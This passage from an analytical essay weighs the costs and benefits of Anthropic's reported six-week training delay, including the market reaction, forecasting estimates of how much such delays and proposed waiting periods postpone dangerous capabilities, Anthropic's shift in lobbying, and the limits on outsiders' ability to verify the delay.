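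Amodei thinks that good practices spread between companies mainly through employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because it helps them get hired. Still, the idea fits the OpenAI case, in which employees were the people best able to punish the company.

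### What six weeks cost and what they bought

Amodei called the delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had warned in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. But the company continued its smaller-scale research (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), and it had released new models for customers in September and November. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. If they stay there, this may cost the company more than the delay.

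Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Hamilton's method cannot show how much of the rise the delay caused, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had no usual pattern to compare with. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Still, investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

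The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the safety benefit of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

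Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. He proposed a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long such waits would delay superintelligence. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

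| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One training run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | 37 days |
| A 60-day wait after every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

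A repeated wait has more effect because it slows every round in which AI helps build better AI. All these figures depend on an uncertain model of how fast that process will go. They also leave out the benefit of better security, which could be large if it stopped a government or criminal group from stealing the next model. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the delay could set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors while giving the world hardly any more time to prepare.

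Lifland calls the announcement a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Common Dreams quoted Representative Greg Casar as saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better. Amodei partly agreed, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

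Publicity seems to have affected Anthropic's lobbying more clearly than its training schedule. The draft bill that Politico revealed in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Tech Trenches. Within days of the full text appearing, an Anthropic official said the company would revise that part. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic has not yet had to give anything up for this reversal, because Congress has not passed a bill of either kind. The reversal will be easier to judge once the company has to choose between a weak federal law and none.

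Amodei said Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see training start, so they have to take the company's word for both. Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic could check, but thezvi reports that they have not received the full employee-like access the company promised, partly because Anthropic wants to protect its intellectual property. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, it can face penalties under securities law for lying to them about a delay, but the law does not stop it from ending one early.
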